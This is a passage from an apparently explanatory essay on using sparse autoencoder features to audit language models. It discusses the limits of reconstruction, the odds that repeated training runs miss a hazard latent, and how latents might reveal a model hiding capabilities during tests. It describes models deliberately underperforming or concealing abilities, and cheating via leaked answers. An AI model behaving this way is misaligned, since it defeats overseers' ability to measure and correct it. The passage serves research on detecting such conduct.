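*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies this missing part, $x - \hat{x}$. It suggests that the portion that can be predicted linearly from the activation consists mostly of features the SAE has not yet learned and information that is not sparse. The rest appears to be mostly error that the SAE introduces. A developer could train a probe on $x - \hat{x}$ to separate texts labelled as hazardous from harmless ones. If the probe succeeds, the SAE has left out something relevant to that hazard. This check works only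 for hazards that somebody has thought to label.

Even a perfect reconstruction of a model's activations would not be enough to establish what the model can do. Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE can reproduce an activation without reproducing the computation that led to it. In their hypothetical case, researchers examine 30 percent of a model's computations and report finding no mechanism for deception, but a mechanism could still be in the other 70 percent. This case requires a way to measure the percentage, and there is no agreed way to do that for a real model.

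Even small networks have surprised careful researchers. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the algorithm the networks had learned, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both explanations were incomplete.

Repeating SAE training reduces the risk of missing a latent, but by less than it may seem. Suppose a hazard latent appears in 30 percent of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that five runs all miss it is

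$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

or 17 percent. Getting this below 1 percent takes 13 runs. A developer looking for an unknown latent doesn't know the 30 percent figure, however. Five runs without the latent are strong evidence only against rates above about 45 percent, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. If the latent appears in 2 percent of runs, five runs will miss it 90 percent of the time.

The runs may also fail together, because they usually share the same training text and layer. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the text contains too few examples for any run to learn the latent. If it contains enough, each run learns the latent 60 percent of the time. The overall rate is still 30 percent, but the chance that all five runs miss the latent is now

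$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4^5 \approx 0.51$$

More seeds cannot bring this below 50 percent. To do better, the developer would have to vary what the runs share, for example by adding specialist text or training SAEs on other layers. Even if none of those runs produced a latent for an ability, the model could still build that ability from ordinary features.

### What features could add to capability tests

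Capability tests avoid many of these problems because they measure performance directly. One of the tests in the auditing game gave models command-line tools and 78 security challenges, each with a hidden piece of text to find. A model that finds the text has shown the ability, whatever its latents look like. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, be hiding it, or have needed a better prompt or an example.

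Features could help most with these failures. If latents for deliberate error or concealment are unusually active during a failed test, the developer has a reason to try fine-tuning on that task. Fine-tuning on every task is slow, and the investigators missed Oak partly because they ran out of time. Latents could also suggest subjects that the existing tests leave out. If latents for cheating or for having privileged information are active when a model succeeds, the developer could check whether it solved the task or found a leaked answer.

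These are mostly proposals for now. Researchers could test the main one by repeating the auditing game with two teams that have equal time and the same access to training, but giving SAE latents to only one of them. The latents would be worth using if that team recovered more hidden performance or made fewer false accusations.

Features could also help check whether an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge has worked. If the model's score falls but its hazard latents respond to the questions as before, the developer should suspect that the knowledge is still there. The developer should try retraining the model to see whether the knowledge returns, even if the latents stop responding, because CRISP suppressed its chosen latents and retraining still brought much of the knowledge back.
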